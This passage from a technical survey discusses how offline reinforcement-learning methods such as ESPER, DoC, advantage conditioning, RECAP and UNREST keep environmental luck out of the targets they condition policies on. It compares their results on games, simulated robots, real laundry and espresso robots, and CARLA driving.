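The *consistency theorem* is that V(z) equals the average return the policy actually obtains when it conditions on z. It holds when the two constraints are met, the environment behaves as it did in the log, and the networks fit the data perfectly. Zero mutual information means that, after any history and action, the outcomes in the log have the same probabilities with every code. These are also the environment's probabilities. The rest of the proof follows the earlier one. The policy has the same action probabilities as the log and the environment has the same outcome probabilities, so the average return is the same.

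A code that contains no information is also consistent. Its V is the old controller's average return, and the policy imitates that controller. Consistency prevents a user from expecting 100 and getting 1, but the quality of the best code depends on what the encoder learned about behaviour. The theorem also assumes that V is exact. When V has errors, picking the highest of many estimates tends to select a code whose value is overestimated.

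### Why an ordinary penalty is not enough

Other researchers had already conditioned policies on learned summaries of the future. They usually based their methods on the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a network that compresses data into a code and is penalised for the amount of information the code contains. Here the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q(z | τ) and the prior p(z | s₀).

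Yang and colleagues object that this penalty does not distinguish information about behaviour from information about luck, and call the choice of β a "lose-lose" trade-off. If β is 1 or more, the penalty removes both, and the policy learns only the average behaviour. If β is smaller, information about luck can stay in the code, and the policy cannot reproduce the results the code represents.

With an ideal encoder the trade-off would be milder. A policy that sees the whole history gains nothing from a code that also predicts luck, so any β between 0 and 1 favours leaving luck out, though sometimes only very weakly. In the two-room example with a β of 0.05, the penalty is 0.035 for the misleading code, which records only the press, and 0.016 for the good code, which gives a rule for both rooms. Either code lowers the policy's prediction loss by 0.33, so training can easily settle on the misleading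 one. Raising β to 0.9 separates the two codes clearly, but the good code then improves the total loss by only 0.03, so there is little pressure on the encoder to learn anything. DoC, with its weight of 1, adds a penalty of 0.37 for the misleading code and no penalty for the good one.

Some experiments suggest that luck can be removed from the condition without an adversarial loss. *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction* (2024) describes a model that, like ESPER, summarises an episode in a code, but learns it by maximum likelihood with a more flexible prior. It averaged 0.99 in Connect Four, the same as ESPER. Both scores are too close to the maximum of 1 to show a difference between the methods, but a task with more kinds of chance might reveal one.

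### Tests of DoC

Yang and colleagues compared DoC with Decision Transformer and a VAE version of the same model in three settings. They began with the two-armed bandit, varying how often the old controller chose the good arm from 10% to 50% of the time. DoC matched the best possible average at every frequency. The VAE did about as well when the arms were very different, but its results depended on β when the arms were nearly equal.

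The second test was FrozenLake, a small grid in which the agent has to cross slippery ice to reach a goal. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability p and otherwise slips to one side. The data came from a trained controller that averaged 0.7 in the standard version, where p is one third. The researchers collected 100 episodes for each value of p and replaced a share ε of the controller's actions with random ones.

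| Share of random actions in the data | Result |
|---|---|
| 30% | Decision Transformer, the VAE and DoC perform similarly |
| 50% | DoC leads at every level of slipperiness |
| 70% | Decision Transformer and the VAE barely improve on plain imitation, while DoC still performs reasonably |

The similar scores in the first row are consistent with the earlier pricing result, which also came from a log of good play. Removing luck matters more when the log mixes good and bad behaviour and the agent has to tell them apart.

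The third test used simulated robots, including a reaching arm, a hopper, a running "cheetah" and a humanoid. These simulations are normally deterministic, so Yang and colleagues added random noise to each action before the simulator carried it out. The noise had a standard deviation of (1 − e^(−0.01t)) × sin(t) × σ at step t, with σ at most 1, so its level oscillates by a growing amount over the episode. The oscillations take a few hundred steps to approach full size, and in the reaching task, which lasts only 50 steps, they never exceed 39% of it. For a four-legged robot in a maze, they added noise to a tenth of the rewards instead of to the actions.

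DoC and the VAE generally beat Decision Transformer on these tasks. DoC's advantage was clearest on harder tasks such as the cheetah and the humanoid. The VAE failed on the reaching arm when β was 1, as expected from the argument about large penalties. In general, the tuning favoured the VAE, which used the best of three values of β, while DoC used one fixed value.

Part of DoC's lead over Decision Transformer may come from a poor choice of target rather than from luck in the labels. DoC chose its code with a learned value function, while Decision Transformer received one fixed target per task, such as 6,000 for the cheetah. The experiments also included neither ESPER nor a value-based method such as CQL, so they do not show whether DoC is the best choice for a noisy task.

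### Objections to ESPER

Yang and colleagues raise two objections to ESPER besides the missing memory, the first of which concerns random rewards. ESPER's transition model predicts only the next state, so it can't detect luck that affects only the reward. For example, a slot machine's display might look the same whether the player wins or loses. If the clustering model receives the rewards as input, it can put all the wins in one group without changing the transition model's prediction loss. That group's average return is then as misleading as a realised return. Treating the reward as part of the next state avoids this problem, which is in effect what DoC does.

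The second objection is that ESPER still conditions on a return, so two very different behaviours with the same average get the same label. Suppose the delivery robot's canal path returned 5 instead of 6, the same as the bridge's average. An agent asked for 5 would then choose randomly between the canal's certain 5 and the bridge's gamble on 10 or 0. Its average return would still be 5, but a user who needs the parcel to arrive on time couldn't ask for the canal. DoC gives the two routes different codes, so the policy follows a single route once the software selects a code.

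Merging groups of episodes that have the same average return can also produce bad actions when actions are continuous. Engineers usually train policies for these tasks to minimise the squared error of the predicted action, so the best prediction is the average of the actions in the data. If one group steers left around a pillar and another steers right, an agent conditioned on their shared average return may drive straight into the pillar. This error is not caused by luck, since it would also occur in a fully deterministic task.

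### Limits that the two methods share

ESPER's clustering is only as good as its model of the environment. The independence rule concerns the true probabilities of the next state, but training penalises the clustering model only for information that the transition model can use. If the transition model is too weak to detect how the groups relate to the next state, the groups can still contain luck even when the losses look fine. Paster and colleagues list the need for a good dynamics model as a limitation, along with the instability of adversarial training. When two networks are trained against each other, a small change in settings can let one dominate, and neither loss alone shows how far training has progressed.

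DoC's scoring function only has to distinguish real outcomes from random ones, which is easier than predicting a whole next state such as an image. But DoC is also adversarial, because the scoring function maximises the quantity that the encoder minimises. A weak scoring function would similarly leave luck in the condition.

After training, a builder can test whether the labels still contain information about luck. One way is to train a new, larger transition model twice, once with the groups or codes as an input and once without, and compare the two on episodes held back from training. If the model with the extra input predicts better, the labels still contain information about luck. Another way is to run the agent many times with the same label and compare its average return with the value the label stands for.

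Neither method can stitch, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge for DoC. Both methods correct the values assigned to behaviours in the log, then choose among those behaviours. In the earlier example of the depot and the junction, the group of trips from the depot still averages 0, and no code that occurs in those trips leads to the correct road.

Both methods have also given weak results in driving tasks, and neither has replaced conditioning on realised returns. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists ESPER and DoC among the remedies for randomness, but its own agent conditions on realised returns and was tested on robot benchmarks with little or no randomness.

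### Opponents stronger than those in the log

An expected return is an average over what the environment did while the old controller was collecting data. If the environment includes another player, the average depends on how well that player played. Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* that ESPER and DoC overfit to the opponents in the log. In their simplest example, an opponent that moves at random makes one action look better on average, so an agent trained on expected-return labels picks it. A competent opponent can reduce the return from that action to 0, but can reduce the return from the alternative only to 1.

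Their own method, ARDT, labels each action with the return that would follow if the opponent replied as harmfully as possible and the agent then played as well as possible. They trained the methods on a mixture of weak and strong Connect Four games, with the agent always moving first, and tested them against four opponents. Each opponent played optimally for a fixed share of its moves and at random otherwise. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

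| Opponent's share of optimal moves | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% | −1 | −0.98 | −1 |

This is the most informative independent test of ESPER. ESPER beat Decision Transformer against every level of opponent, including opponents stronger than many in the data, so averaging helps outside the conditions the theorem covers. But its score fell steeply as the opponent improved. The near-perfect 0.99 in the original experiment depended on the opponent having the same weakness in training and testing. All three methods lost almost every game against perfect play, although the player who moves first in Connect Four can always force a win.

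Results were mixed on simulated robots, where an adversary pushed against the robot's movements. Tang and colleagues tested each method against eight adversaries and recorded its worst average return. Averaged over three datasets, ESPER scored 1,706 on the cheetah and 437 on a walking robot, compared with 1,379 and 411 for Decision Transformer. On the hopper, ESPER averaged 78 to Decision Transformer's 247 and scored lower on all three datasets. Decision Transformer's hopper scores varied widely between training runs, but the gap is large enough to show that expected-return labels do not always help in continuous tasks.

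ARDT brings back the problem of luck in another form. It estimates the agent's best later play using something close to the highest outcome in the log, which a lucky next state can raise just as a good action can. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* gives an example in which the safe actions have a payoff of 8. Under the opponent's best reply, the risky action gives 5 with 90% probability and 15 with 10% probability, an average of 6. ARDT can overvalue the risky action because of the rare 15.

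The same paper's method, CART, averages over the random next states before assuming the worst reply, so it gives the risky action a label of 6. In five small games, with a log of 100,000 random episodes, CART had the highest worst-case returns, ahead of ARDT and Decision Transformer. The comparison did not include ESPER or DoC. CART computes its averages with the kind of value learning that RCSL was meant to avoid.

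## Conditioning on value and advantage estimates

ESPER and DoC sort episodes into groups and average the returns within each group. A value function needs no grouping, because Q(s, a) already averages over everything that can follow an action. A designer can therefore learn a value function first, use it to label the logged actions, and then run the usual supervised training. This can also let an agent combine parts of different episodes, which neither ESPER nor DoC can do. But some ways of using the value function in the label, including several well-known ones, produce labels that still depend on luck.

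### Raising the labels that are too low

In the earlier depot and junction example, every logged trip from the depot returned 0, although other trips show that a robot at the junction can get 1. The step from the depot to the junction is labelled 0 only because the old controller then took the wrong road.

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, correct such labels. They train conservative Q-learning (CQL) on the log to estimate V, here the return that a good policy could get from each state. They then work backwards through each episode. In Decision Transformer, the label of a step is its reward plus the label of the next step. In Q-learning Decision Transformer (QDT), it is

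label(t) = r(t) + max(label(t+1), V(s(t+1))).

V is 1 at the junction, so the step that leads there gets a label of 0 + max(0, 1) = 1. The dead end and the wrong road keep their labels of 0. After training on these labels, an agent asked for 1 drives to the junction and takes the correct road.

Yamagata and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with 100 random episodes, after removing the one that came close to the best return. Decision Transformer scored 15.9, CQL 40.0 and QDT 42.2. They also used four mazes designed to test stitching, each with two versions of the reward. QDT beat Decision Transformer on six of the eight resulting datasets but trailed CQL on seven.

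QDT does not remove the effect of luck from its labels, because it takes the larger of the realised return and the value estimate, which can raise a label but never lower it. A bridge trip that returned 10 keeps its label of 10 even if the value estimate is lower. The delivery robot would still cross the bridge when asked for a return of 10.

### Changing the request instead of the label

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) start from ordinary return labels, but at every state they replace the old target with the highest return-to-go logged from that state. At the depot this is 0, so the robot goes to the junction half the time. At the junction the target rises to 1, and the robot takes the correct road.

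The first choice is still random, with even odds. To fix this, Liu and colleagues add a backward pass like QDT's, with the highest logged return in place of V. One pass gives the step to the junction a label of 1. They prove that in a deterministic task of H steps, H − 1 passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only actions the old controller took.

In larger tasks, a network must estimate the highest return. Liu and colleagues train it to predict a high quantile, such as the level that 99% of returns stay below. In their maze test, a 95% quantile was high enough when 10% of the episodes went straight to the goal, but they needed a 99% quantile when only 1% did. A quantile high enough to capture good behaviour that occurs in 1% of episodes will also capture a lucky payoff that is equally rare.

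The proven improvement is therefore in stitching and does not extend to handling luck. In the delivery robot example, the highest logged return from the depot is 10, so this method sends the robot over the bridge, for an average return of 5. A fixed target of 6 would have earned 6. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in random environments the policy they aim for can be arbitrarily far from the best one, and they call this an open problem.

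Their benchmark results also suggest that value learning accounts for most of the performance in practice. The scores below are totals over nine walking-robot datasets and the success rate in one maze for a four-legged robot. Where they tried two variants, the scores are for the better one. QT is an earlier transformer that uses a learned Q-function.

| Method | Uses a learned Q-function | Walking robots, total | Maze |
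|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | No | 673 | 0 |
| With the new requests | No | 688 | 3 |
| With the new requests and a Q-function | Yes | 765 | 50 |
| QT | Yes | 808 | 59 |

### From returns to advantages

A different option is to drop returns from the condition altogether and label each action with its advantage, the amount by which it beats the old policy's average in that state. The case for this rests on an identity that holds in random environments too:

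J(new) − J(old) = the new policy's average total of A(s, a) over an episode.

If every action the new policy takes has a positive advantage A under the old policy, the new policy must have a higher expected return J than the old one.

*ACT* trains a transformer on labels of this kind. A positive advantage is a sensible target in every state, whereas a return of 10 may be easy from one state and impossible from another. Another network predicts the highest advantage among the logged actions in the current state, and ACT conditions the agent on that prediction. Using the same positive number in every state instead made performance much worse on one hopping-robot dataset. However, users can no longer specify a particular result, so a game designer who wants an opponent of middling strength cannot get one by asking for a high advantage.

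ACT computes the advantage in two ways. One subtracts the output of a V network from that of a Q network. The Q network learns by squared error, so it predicts an average over the possible next states, which removes luck from the label. The other way uses what happened in the logged episode:

A = (rewards over the next n steps) + V(state after n steps) − V(current state).

The label depends mostly on the value function when n is small and mostly on the episode's rewards when n is large, so increasing n makes the label less sensitive to errors in V but more sensitive to luck. When n covers the rest of the episode, the label is the realised return minus V. Kumar, Peng and Levine had already used this version in 2019.

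The choice of n also determines whether the agent can stitch. Suppose half of all logged visits to the junction ended with a return of 1, so V is 0.5 at the junction and 0 at the depot. With n = 1, the advantage of going to the junction is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the advantage of going to the dead end is 0. If n covers the whole trip, both choices have an advantage of 0, because every trip from the depot returned 0.

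ACT used a different label for each type of task, so a builder would need to know the task type before choosing one. For random tasks the label was Q minus V, which produced the perfect score on 2048 and also outperformed Decision Transformer and QDT on walking robots with random noise in their actions. For the deterministic walking tasks, ACT used n = 1. When all rewards were held back until the end of the episode, it used whole-episode labels and averaged 81.7, against 88.0 for Decision Transformer and 13.4 for CQL.

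ACT's lead over QDT on the ordinary walking tasks is smaller than the ACT paper's results table suggests. Five of the six QDT scores in that table match the ones Yamagata and colleagues reported for delayed rewards, while ACT's own scores are for rewards at every step. Using QDT's scores for rewards at every step instead reduces ACT's average lead from 21 points to 12.

### Adjusting the strength at run time

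An agent conditioned on good actions still takes some mediocre ones if the old controller took them often. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) strengthen the conditioning with *guidance*, a technique from image generation. An image model follows a prompt more closely if the software exaggerates the difference between its outputs with and without the prompt.

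Their method, CFGRL, labels each logged action as good if its estimated advantage is at least 0 and bad otherwise. A single network learns to produce actions given the label. In a random 10% of training examples the software hides the label, so the network also learns to act without one. At run time the software computes both predictions and combines them:

prediction without label + w × (prediction with "good" − prediction without label).

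By Bayes' rule, conditioning on "good" with weight w gives a policy proportional to β(a | s) × P(good | s, a)^w, where β is the old controller's policy. A weight of 0 imitates the old controller, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. Weights above 1 favour actions with a high P(good | s, a) more strongly than ordinary conditioning does.

The two-armed bandit from the discussion of success conditioning shows the effect of the exponent. If "good" means a success, exponents of 1, 2 and 3 raise the use of the good arm from 10% to 50%, 90% and 98.8% respectively. One, two and three rounds of success conditioning give the same figures, but guidance produces them from one fixed log, without new attempts.

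Frans and colleagues prove that a policy of this form is at least as good as the old one for any w of 0 or more, as long as the weighting increases with the true advantage. On 17 simulated tasks, they compared CFGRL with other ways of turning a value function into a policy, using the same value function for every method. CFGRL had or tied for the highest average on 13 of them, although results varied widely between the four training runs. The designer can also tune w without retraining, whereas the other methods fix the equivalent setting during training.

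### RECAP on real robots

The largest test of advantage conditioning so far comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, November 2025) introduced a method called RECAP and a robot model trained with it. The model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs arm movements.

1. Robots attempt the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
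2. A value network learns to predict the return from each moment to the end of the episode. The reward is −1 per step, with a large penalty for failure, so the value is roughly minus the number of steps still needed. The network trains directly on observed returns. It predicts a probability for each of 201 ranges of return, and the software takes the average.
3. The software computes an advantage for every logged action with the n-step formula and compares it with a threshold chosen for each task.
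4. The robot model trains on all the data, good and bad, with an extra line of text before the action. The line reads "Advantage: positive" above the threshold and "Advantage: negative" below it. Expert corrections always count as positive. The software leaves the line out 30% of the time.
5. At run time the line always reads "Advantage: positive". The operator can add guidance, usually with a weight between 1.5 and 2.5, because high weights can make the movements too aggressive.

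The team can then collect more attempts and repeat the cycle. Both networks start each cycle from their pre-trained versions, which Amin and colleagues found useful for preventing drift.

As an example of the third step, suppose the value network predicts 1,000 more steps to a folded shirt and, 50 steps later, predicts 930. The robot spent 50 steps and got 70 steps closer, so the advantage is +20.

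Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. On the two hardest tasks, varied laundry and espresso, training on the robots' own attempts more than doubled *throughput* (the number of successes per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. On boxes, throughput fell after the first cycle, then doubled after the second. In a stricter test, a shirt counted as folded only if the collar faced up, and the robot succeeded 97% of the time after two cycles of 600 attempts each.

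The baselines were earlier versions of the model and two other methods of learning from the same robot data, PPO and advantage-weighted regression. Advantage-weighted regression imitates every logged action but gives more weight to those with higher advantages. Both methods had much lower throughput than RECAP on the T-shirts and shorts task.

None of the baselines was conditioned on realised returns, so the results don't show that advantages are better labels than returns. The comparison with PPO and advantage-weighted regression shows only that RECAP makes good use of its advantage estimates. The doubled throughput is relative to the model before it had learned from its own attempts, so it includes the effect of extra data and, on some tasks, of expert corrections. On the T-shirt task, the team used no corrections, and throughput still rose by 50% over two cycles.

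### How luck gets back in

RECAP's labels are only partly averaged, because each one depends on a single logged continuation and the value function averages only over what might happen after it.

Suppose an old controller uses two actions equally often. The safe action always leads to a state with a value of 0.55. The risky action leads to a state valued at 0.9 with probability 0.3 and otherwise to one valued at 0.2, so its expected value is 0.41. The value of the starting state is (0.55 + 0.41)/2 = 0.48, and the true advantages are +0.07 for the safe action and −0.07 for the risky one.

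Labels based on one sample give the safe action an advantage of +0.07 every time. They give the risky action 0.9 − 0.48 = +0.42 in 30% of cases and −0.28 in the rest. An agent trained on these labels and asked for a positive advantage will sometimes take the risky action, because some of that action's labels are positive.

| Threshold | Safe actions labelled positive | Risky actions labelled positive | Agent's use of the risky action | Average value obtained |
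|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Old controller) | – | – | 50% | 0.48 |
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 23% | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0.41 |

With a threshold of 0, the agent improves on the old controller but still takes the risky action nearly a quarter of the time. With a threshold of 0.1, it always takes the risky action, even though that action is worse than average. This is the return-thresholding problem again, with "went better than expected" as the criterion for success. A perfect Q function would avoid it, because only the safe action's advantage would exceed 0 and no action's would exceed 0.1. The designer would then know that a threshold of 0.1 was too high.

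Amin and colleagues describe the threshold and the guidance weight as loosely connected, since both sharpen the policy, but in this example the two have opposite effects. With the threshold at 0, a guidance weight of 2 cuts the use of the risky action from 23% to 8%, while a higher threshold raises it to 100%. Amin and colleagues preferred to rely on the threshold because strong guidance can cause aggressive movements. In a task where luck matters, a low threshold with moderate guidance would be safer.

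The amount of luck in RECAP's labels depends on how many steps of observed reward they include. According to an appendix to the paper, training on a particular task uses 50 steps of observed reward and then the value estimate. The robot receives 50 commands a second, so if each command is one step, this covers about one second of a task that can take several minutes. A lucky slip of the cloth within that second can make a poor movement look good, but the value function averages over luck later in the attempt.

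In pre-training, which covers many tasks and tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, the estimate uses the observed rewards through to the end of the episode, so luck at any later point can affect the label. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has a higher variance, but it needs only one call to the value network per example, and they found that it worked well with large amounts of varied data. More data would not correct the bias in the example above, because the proportions in the table already assume an unlimited log.

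According to the same appendix, the thresholds label about 30% of the data positive in pre-training and usually about 40% of the robot's attempts in later training, but only about 10% for T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was reliable but slow. In the example, the harmful threshold labels 15% of actions positive, so settings in this range can select for luck if some actions have much more variable results than others. It is unknown whether this happened in the laundry tasks. Replaying the same movement from similar starting positions and comparing the resulting advantages would give some indication.

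A label called an "advantage" may still reflect a single realised outcome. *D&A* (2026) computes the advantage as the observed return from a step minus a single average over the whole dataset, then uses CFGRL to condition a policy on it. Subtracting the same number from every return doesn't change their order, so the policy is still conditioned on realised returns. For the delivery robot, the average would be 5.5, and the lucky bridge trip would still have the highest label, at +4.5.

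### What the value function costs

RCSL was attractive because it needed no value function, and these methods reintroduce one. RECAP stays simpler than the others because its value network learns from observed returns by ordinary supervised training. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this is less optimal than learning a Q function, but found it simple and highly reliable. RECAP still requires training two large networks instead of one, setting a threshold for each task, and recomputing the labels whenever the value network changes.

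Errors in the value function pass directly into the labels. On one walking-robot dataset with delayed rewards, CQL overestimated the value of most states, although it is designed not to. QDT uses the larger of the return and the estimated value as its label, so its labels were inflated too. It scored 29.6, against 51.6 for plain Decision Transformer, the method it was meant to improve. When Yamagata and colleagues made CQL much more conservative, QDT's score rose to 46.9, still below Decision Transformer's.

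Some overestimation is deliberate. Many methods fit V with an *expectile*, a kind of average that gives more weight to results above the estimate, so that V reflects the best logged actions instead of the average ones. An expectile of 0.5 is the ordinary average. If a state leads to 10 or 0 with equal probability, an expectile of 0.7 gives it a value of 7, and one of 0.9 gives it 9. ACT fits its V network to sampled next states, so a high expectile would favour lucky transitions as well as good actions. It therefore used 0.5 on the random tasks and went up to 0.7 only on deterministic ones. Fitting V to the output of a Q network avoids favouring lucky transitions, because Q has already averaged over the next states.

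It can also be unclear whose behaviour a value estimate averages over. *ALOE* (2026) points out that robot data mixes old versions of the policy, human control and recoveries from mistakes, and that no single policy the robot could run would behave like this mixture. Suppose experts rescued most attempts in which the robot was losing its grip. A value function trained on those attempts would rate a slipping grip as fairly harmless, even though no expert will rescue the robot when it works alone. The movements that caused the slip would then get labels that are too high.

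### Comparisons from 2026

Later robot studies have tested related methods, but mostly with several changes at once. *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) used Evo-RL, a framework that alternates between collecting attempts and retraining. An imitation-trained model succeeded at folding clothes 75% of the time and at wiping a table 70% of the time, and Evo-RL raised both to 90%. Adding the paper's own method, which makes the robot try more varied movements, raised both to 95%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the last gain is one extra success per task.

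*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) conditions a robot model on a number between 0 and 1 that represents progress. Every moment of a successful attempt or successful recovery gets a 1, and the movements that led to a mistake get a 0. In tests where the robot had to recover from something going wrong, average success rose from 20% to 75%. The method labels failures more carefully, but giving a whole successful attempt a 1 is still conditioning on a realised outcome. Liufu and colleagues do not claim that their method is better than RECAP.

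*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the value function but drops the conditioning. It argues that RECAP's cycle is slow and that RECAP ignores information from the value function about how to adjust an action, which the paper's method uses to update the policy directly. A fleet of 16 two-armed robots reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks, including making tea and restocking groceries. The value network learns a whole distribution of returns, so that averaging does not hide rare but repeatable successes. But when a log contains only one such success, we can't tell from the log whether it was repeatable or lucky.

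*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) addresses the choice of n by accounting for the variance of multi-step estimates when learning values. Its method outperformed others with similar policy networks on most tasks with a simulated hand, and the paper attributes the gain to the value learning. None of these comparisons keeps the data and policy network the same and changes only the label, from a realised return to an estimated advantage. ACT's tests on 2048 and the noisy walking robots come closer, but its transformer design also differs from Decision Transformer's.

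## Limiting the target where events are unpredictable

A car that enters a junction may cross safely or crash, depending on what another driver does. A long trip contains many such moments, so its total return is weak evidence about any single choice the agent made. ESPER, DoC and advantage labels deal with this by averaging over what might have happened. A simpler option is to count only the rewards up to the next unpredictable event. Researchers have tested this in simulated traffic, alongside planning methods that predict several possible futures before choosing an action.

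### Planning for good luck and for bad luck

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced Trajectory Transformer, which learns to predict whole sequences of states, actions and rewards. It chooses actions by *beam search*, a procedure from language software that extends several candidate sequences step by step and keeps the best few, in this case those with the highest predicted reward. The predicted reward includes an estimate of the reward that would follow the end of the sequence, because searching only for immediate reward could make the agent short-sighted.

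Beam search selects the next state in the same way as the action, although the agent controls only the action. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. The first leads to 10 or −10 and the second to 6 or 4, each with equal probability, so the averages are 0 and 5. Beam search chooses the first action because it finds the sequence that ends in 10.

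Their own method, SPLT, trains one model to generate behaviours for the car and another to generate responses from the traffic. A code of up to four binary digits selects the behaviour, and a second such code selects the response, such as whether an oncoming car turns or goes straight. Both codes stay fixed for the length of the plan, so there are at most 16 × 16 = 256 futures, and SPLT can simulate them all. It finds the lowest predicted return for each behaviour, picks the behaviour whose lowest return is highest, carries out the first action and plans again. In the example, the lowest returns are −10 and 4, so SPLT takes the second action.

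Villaflor and colleagues tested the methods on a car that follows another for ten seconds. The car earns reward for distance and loses 100 if it crashes. In half of the trials, the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment.

| Method | Average return | Trials without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the log as target | 28.5 | 50% |
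| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, standard search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |
| SPLT | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best controller in the log | 78.6 | 100% |

With the highest target, Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. SPLT did as well as the best controller because it could keep a safe distance without giving up much speed.

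But planning for the worst case ignores how likely that case is. If the first action in the earlier example led to 100 or 3, it would average 51.5, but SPLT would still choose the second action because 3 is less than 4. In heavy traffic, almost any movement could end badly, depending on how other drivers respond.

### Cutting the return at surprises

Li, Nie and colleagues proposed UNREST in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (2023), which they presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2024. UNREST has no model of the traffic. It keeps the design of Decision Transformer but changes which rewards count toward the label.

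1. Two networks learn to predict the distribution of the return from each step onwards. One sees the states and actions up to the previous step, and the other also sees the newest state.
2. The software computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. A large value means that the newest state changed the expected result a great deal.
3. A step with a divergence above 3 starts an uncertain stretch, which lasts until about two seconds have passed without another such step.
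4. In a predictable stretch, the label is the sum of rewards up to the next cut, together with the number of steps until then. In an uncertain stretch the label is blank, so the model learns to imitate the logged driver.

Suppose the first network predicts a return of 60 with a standard deviation of 20. The newest state shows the car ahead braking hard, and the second network predicts 20 with a standard deviation of 3. If both predictions are normal distributions, the divergence is 3.4, and the software cuts the episode at that point. If the new state had only moved the prediction from 60 to 61, the divergence would be about 0.001. In the driving data, the divergence rose as the car approached a traffic light or a turn, then fell once the car had stopped or completed the turn.

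When the agent drives, it aims for a target return over the next 100 steps, or ten seconds. A network predicts which returns are possible over that period, and the software sets the target at the 70th percentile. The software also looks up the five logged states most similar to the current one. If their average divergence is high, it removes the target and the agent imitates the logged driver.

Li and colleagues adapted Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on the shortfall to these shorter targets by replacing the length of the episode with the length of the stretch. The bound grows with the square of that length. If the randomness ε and the coverage α stay the same, cutting 1,000 steps to 100 therefore divides the bound by 100, while the largest possible return falls only by a factor of 10. However, the guarantee covers only the rewards within the stretch, and the proof does not establish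 how small ε is when the threshold is 3.

The divergence is also an imperfect test for luck, because it depends on which event occurred. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1% of similar situations, and the return depends entirely on whether it does. With exact probabilities, the divergence is 4.6 when it brakes and 0.01 when it doesn't, so the software cuts only the episodes with braking. A driver who follows too closely gets a full, high label 99% of the time, and any crash falls in a stretch with no label. Averaging the divergence over both outcomes would treat them alike, but this requires predicting what the traffic might do, which UNREST was meant to make unnecessary.

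### The comparison in CARLA

Li and colleagues ran their main test in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The training data was 30 hours of driving by CARLA's built-in autopilot in four towns and four kinds of weather. Other cars had random speeds and fields of view that the agent could not observe. The researchers trained each method three times and tested it in one of the training towns and in a new town. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for the driving scores. Higher infraction scores mean fewer or less serious violations.

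| Method | Driving score, familiar town | Driving score, new town | Share of route covered, familiar town | Infraction score, familiar town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 51.9 ± 1.9 | 45.6 ± 5.2 | 80% | 54.5 |
| Decision Transformer | 55.2 ± 2.0 | 47.6 ± 1.2 | 83% | 57.4 |
| ESPER | 54.8 ± 2.0 | 51.2 ± 3.1 | 77% | 56.2 |
| DoC | 56.9 ± 3.1 | 54.4 ± 2.3 | 79% | 60.3 |
| ACT | 57.5 ± 2.7 | 55.2 ± 4.3 | 78% | 61.8 |
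| Trajectory Transformer | 58.3 ± 3.3 | 54.8 ± 2.2 | 78% | 63.6 |
| SPLT | 57.8 ± 4.9 | 56.4 ± 6.1 | 37% | 73.9 |
| UNREST | 63.5 ± 3.2 | 62.9 ± 4.0 | 84% | 70.2 |
| Autopilot | 74.0 ± 6.0 | 75.3 ± 1.3 | 84% | 82.8 |

UNREST had the highest driving score of the learned methods in both towns. It beat Decision Transformer by 8 points in the familiar town and 15 in the new one, both well beyond the spread of the training runs. Its lead over the strongest rivals is less certain. In the familiar town its range overlaps with those of Trajectory Transformer and SPLT, and three runs are too few to confirm a 5-point difference. The rivals also ran with default settings, while UNREST used the best of the horizons and thresholds that Li and colleagues tried.

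ESPER and DoC, which had done well in small games, gained little here. In the familiar town, ESPER scored slightly below Decision Transformer and DoC less than 2 points above it. In the new town, ESPER led Decision Transformer by about 4 points and DoC led it by about 7. Li and colleagues suspect that the way these methods learn their labels works poorly on long, complex drives. The data may also have limited the gains, because it all came from one fairly good autopilot and included little bad driving for a better label to separate from the good. Every method scored at least 10 points below the autopilot.

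Li and colleagues also tested the methods on three simulated robots with random noise, the kind of task Yang and colleagues had used to test DoC. The average scores were 84 for Decision Transformer, 89 for ESPER, 93 for DoC and 96 for UNREST. ESPER and DoC can therefore help outside small games, even though their gains in the familiar town were small.

### The cost of caution

SPLT had the best infraction score, but it covered only 37% of the route on average because it often stood still. In Villaflor and colleagues' own earlier CARLA test, it covered 95% of the route and scored 68.5, slightly below a Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned target (70.4). The hidden differences between drivers in the later test may explain the lower coverage, since more varied traffic gives SPLT more bad outcomes to plan against. The default settings may also have suited it badly.

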